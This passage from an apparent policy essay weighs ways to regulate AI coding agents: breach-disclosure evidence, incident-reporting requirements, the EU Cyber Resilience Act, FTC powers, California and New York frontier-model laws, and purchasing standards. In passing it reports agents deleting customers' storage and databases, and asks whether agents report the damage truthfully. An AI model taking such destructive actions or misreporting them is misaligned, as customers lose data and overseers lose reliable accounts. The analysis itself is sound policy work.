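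The lightest form of regulation would let vendors build agents as they like but make them report accidents. The best evidence on how this might work comes from American laws that require companies to tell people when someone may have stolen their personal data. A notice lets people protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit, and companies may improve their security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending one.

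Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimate that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. States passed these laws at different times, and 45 had one by the end of 2009, so the researchers could compare changes in identity theft across states. They used reports that victims made to the US Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009, grouped into six-month periods, for a total of 800 observations. They controlled for lasting differences between states and for nationwide changes from year to year.

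One study of breach disclosure laws did not use breach counts as its measure because such laws make more breaches public, so security could seem to get worse just as it improved. A reporting law for coding agents would have the same effect, and its first annual figures might look alarming even if the agents had not become less safe.

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, studied a longer period and looked at individual parts of the laws. For each state that adopted a provision, Kesari built a comparison from a weighted mix of other states. The effects on reported identity theft differed widely:

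| Provision | Effect on identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Companies must notify the state regulator | About 10% fewer |
| The law also covers encrypted data | About 10% fewer |
| Companies must notify the people affected | About 3–5% fewer |
| Victims can sue | About 3–5% fewer |
| Companies must report even low-risk breaches | About 5% more |

Kesari concludes that the laws work mainly by helping people limit the harm, and that provisions meant to punish companies by damaging their reputations may be counterproductive. The last result in the table may occur because people who receive too many notices stop reading them.

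There is also some direct evidence on whether customers leave after a breach. In 2014, hackers stole 56 million card numbers from the hardware retailer Home Depot. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) compared 20 weeks of debit-card sales at 188 Home Depot stores that had a Lowe's, a rival chain, within three miles and 114 that didn't. They reasoned that customers could easily leave if there was a Lowe's nearby, but found no evidence that sales fell more at those stores.

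But their estimate is imprecise. By the usual statistical standard, it is compatible with a relative drop in sales of up to about 16%. The data on visits are more informative and probably rule out a drop of more than about 5%. The comparison would also miss any loss that affected all the stores equally. Hydari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which customers of another retailer spent less after a breach, though the effect faded.

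For coding agents, these results suggest that the main benefit of disclosure might be to warn other customers in time. A Railway customer lost a storage volume eleven days before the PocketOS accident. A prompt warning could have led other customers to move their backups or remove powerful access tokens, which would have helped even if nobody had left Railway.

### What vendors would have to report

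Existing incident registries can't produce accident rates because they don't know how often people use each agent. A reporting law could fix this, but it would have to ask for more than a list of accidents. The most useful information would include:

- the number of runs for each version of the product, with separate counts for work on live systems and for sessions without permission checks;
- what the user asked for, what the agent did, and which model and harness were involved;
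- which safeguards were on, and whether they failed or limited the damage;
- how much the accident cost, whether anyone recovered the data, and whether the agent reported the damage truthfully;
- whether an attacker played a part.

Separate counts for test and live systems matter because a single accident rate can make the safer agent look worse. Suppose two vendors' agents each complete 10 million runs. The first agent causes 2 accidents per million runs on test systems and 20 per million on live ones. The second causes half as many on each, 1 and 10 per million. If the first does 90% of its runs on test systems and the second does 90% on live ones, the first will have 38 accidents and the second 91, so a buyer who saw only the totals would choose the more dangerous agent.

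Vendors can count runs fairly easily, but they may not know when a run causes damage. A customer can restore a database without telling anyone, and some companies don't let vendors keep records of their sessions. The law would therefore need to give customers and cloud hosts a way to report accidents too.

A reporting rule would also need a sensible threshold. Kesari's finding about low-risk breaches suggests that vendors shouldn't have to notify customers every time an agent deletes a stray file. They could include minor accidents in an annual total and report serious ones to a regulator within days. Published rates would help buyers compare products, and prompt reports could help the regulator spot a dangerous new version.

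### Europe's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for hardware and software that connect to a network. It probably covers coding agents that people install on their computers, but it may not cover a service that runs entirely in a web browser. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are already exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The duty also applies to products that were already on sale.

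A company must send a warning within 24 hours of learning about an exploited flaw or a severe incident, and a fuller report within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, or a month after the fuller report for a severe incident. These reports go to national cybersecurity teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The law also requires companies to inform affected users, but it doesn't create a public record that would let buyers compare products.

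The Act fits attacks better than accidents. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines an exploited vulnerability as one that a malicious actor is using. A severe incident doesn't need an attacker, since ENISA describes it by its effect on the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of the product. An agent that deletes a database makes data unavailable, but a vendor could argue that its product's security worked normally and the agent only used the access it had. The tampered release of Amazon's Q extension would be a much clearer case.

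The Act does more for strangers harmed by insecure software. From December 11, 2027, companies must design their products securely and sell them without known exploitable flaws. They can't avoid this duty by letting an agent write the code, and NCSC Ireland notes that they must also report problems in components from other suppliers. A software company that could face a fine for insecure code has a reason to pay more for an agent that writes secure code. This would partly fix the problem in the earlier example, where the owner of an application had no reason to pay for a $1,000 security check.

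The Cyber Resilience Act's main deadline is still December 2027, but some of the technical standards are late. cyberresilienceact.eu (2026), an independent guide to the law, reported in July that a draft amendment would postpone standards by two months. The timetable in the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act implementation* lists more standards for October 30, 2027, six weeks before companies have to comply.

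### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. When it investigates a vendor of coding agents, it can demand documents and testimony, which could include records of accidents.

These powers are most relevant when customers are harmed. If a vendor advertised a safeguard that didn't work, the FTC could call the claim deceptive even if the contract capped the vendor's liability. It would be harder to call an accidental deletion unfair, because the agency must show that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided the injury, and a vendor would say they should have kept backups. The FTC has also taken action against companies that failed to protect personal data, so it could pursue the owner of an agent-built application that leaked such data. Its consumer protection powers are poorly suited to preventing catastrophes.

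The threat of an investigation gives vendors a reason to make accurate claims about safety, but it could also lead them to make fewer claims. A company that publishes detailed test results gives investigators more to challenge than one that publishes nothing. Requiring all vendors to report would reduce this disadvantage.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and deals mainly with catastrophes. It applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per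 violation.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. The harm must also have certain causes, such as help with making weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control. An accidental deletion might not qualify even if it cost as much as CrowdStrike's outage, and the PocketOS accident certainly wouldn't. The law also generally doesn't cover a company that only builds a harness around someone else's model.

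New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents.

Both state laws let companies write their own safety plans. The laws make it harder for a company to quietly ignore its plan but don't stop it from adopting a weaker one, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. The fines are tiny compared with the value of releasing a leading model early, so the laws probably depend more on publicity and employees who report violations.

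### What regulation costs

Regulation tends to favor large vendors because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on the number of customers. If testing and paperwork cost $500,000 a year, a vendor with a million customers pays 50 cents per customer, while one with a thousand pays $500. To limit this problem, California's law uses a revenue threshold to exempt most startups from its main duties, and the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline. But exemptions leave gaps, since a small vendor's harness can be as dangerous to its customers as a large one's.

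Standards can also become outdated quickly. A law written in early 2025 might well have required coding agents to ask for approval before every risky command, which would have made it harder to replace those prompts with a sandbox or a classifier. Bengio and colleagues write that governments may lock in ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. Rules about results, such as a maximum rate of destructive actions in a test that changes every year, would go out of date more slowly than rules about particular features, but they would require a regulator that could keep the test current.

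Delaying a better tool also costs its users money. In the earlier example of a company with 50 developers, a better agent was worth $5,000 a month, while halving the risk of an accident was worth $2,500 a year. A safety review that delayed the agent by one month would cost the company as much as it gained from two years of lower risk. For ordinary accidents, a slow approval process could do more harm than good. The calculation is very different for a model that might contribute to a catastrophe, because strangers would bear most of the harm.

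Subsidies would avoid some of these problems. Tsoy finds that they can raise both safety investment and companies' profits, but taxpayers would have to pay for them.

### Purchasing standards

Governments and large companies can also demand safer agents when they buy them. In the inequality from the first section, a buyer that insists on a safeguard increases *G*, the extra profit from customers who choose a product for its safety. A vendor should be willing to add a $1 million safeguard to win a contract that would bring $1.5 million in profit, even if no accident would ever hurt its reputation. The vendor may then give the safeguard to everyone, because maintaining two versions of a product is expensive.

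A large buyer could require delayed deletion, accident reports that include run counts, and a higher liability cap for customers who keep backups. It could also test each agent before buying, using Wang and colleagues' inexpensive public tests and private tests that vendors haven't seen. Unlike a law, these requirements can change with each contract, and a vendor that finds them too expensive can sell to someone else.

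The American government has tried something similar with ordinary software. After the SolarWinds hack, it began requiring suppliers to declare that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew the requirement as burdensome and let each agency set its own. Even a careless company can easily sign a declaration, so test results would probably be more useful.

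Buyers mostly protect themselves, however. A bank has reason to ask whether an agent will delete its records, but little reason to pay for protecting strangers from insecure code in someone else's application. A government has more reason to consider the public, though its purchasing departments also want capable software at a low price. Purchasing standards are therefore most promising for preventing accidents that harm customers. Small customers would benefit only if vendors gave everyone the same safeguards by default.
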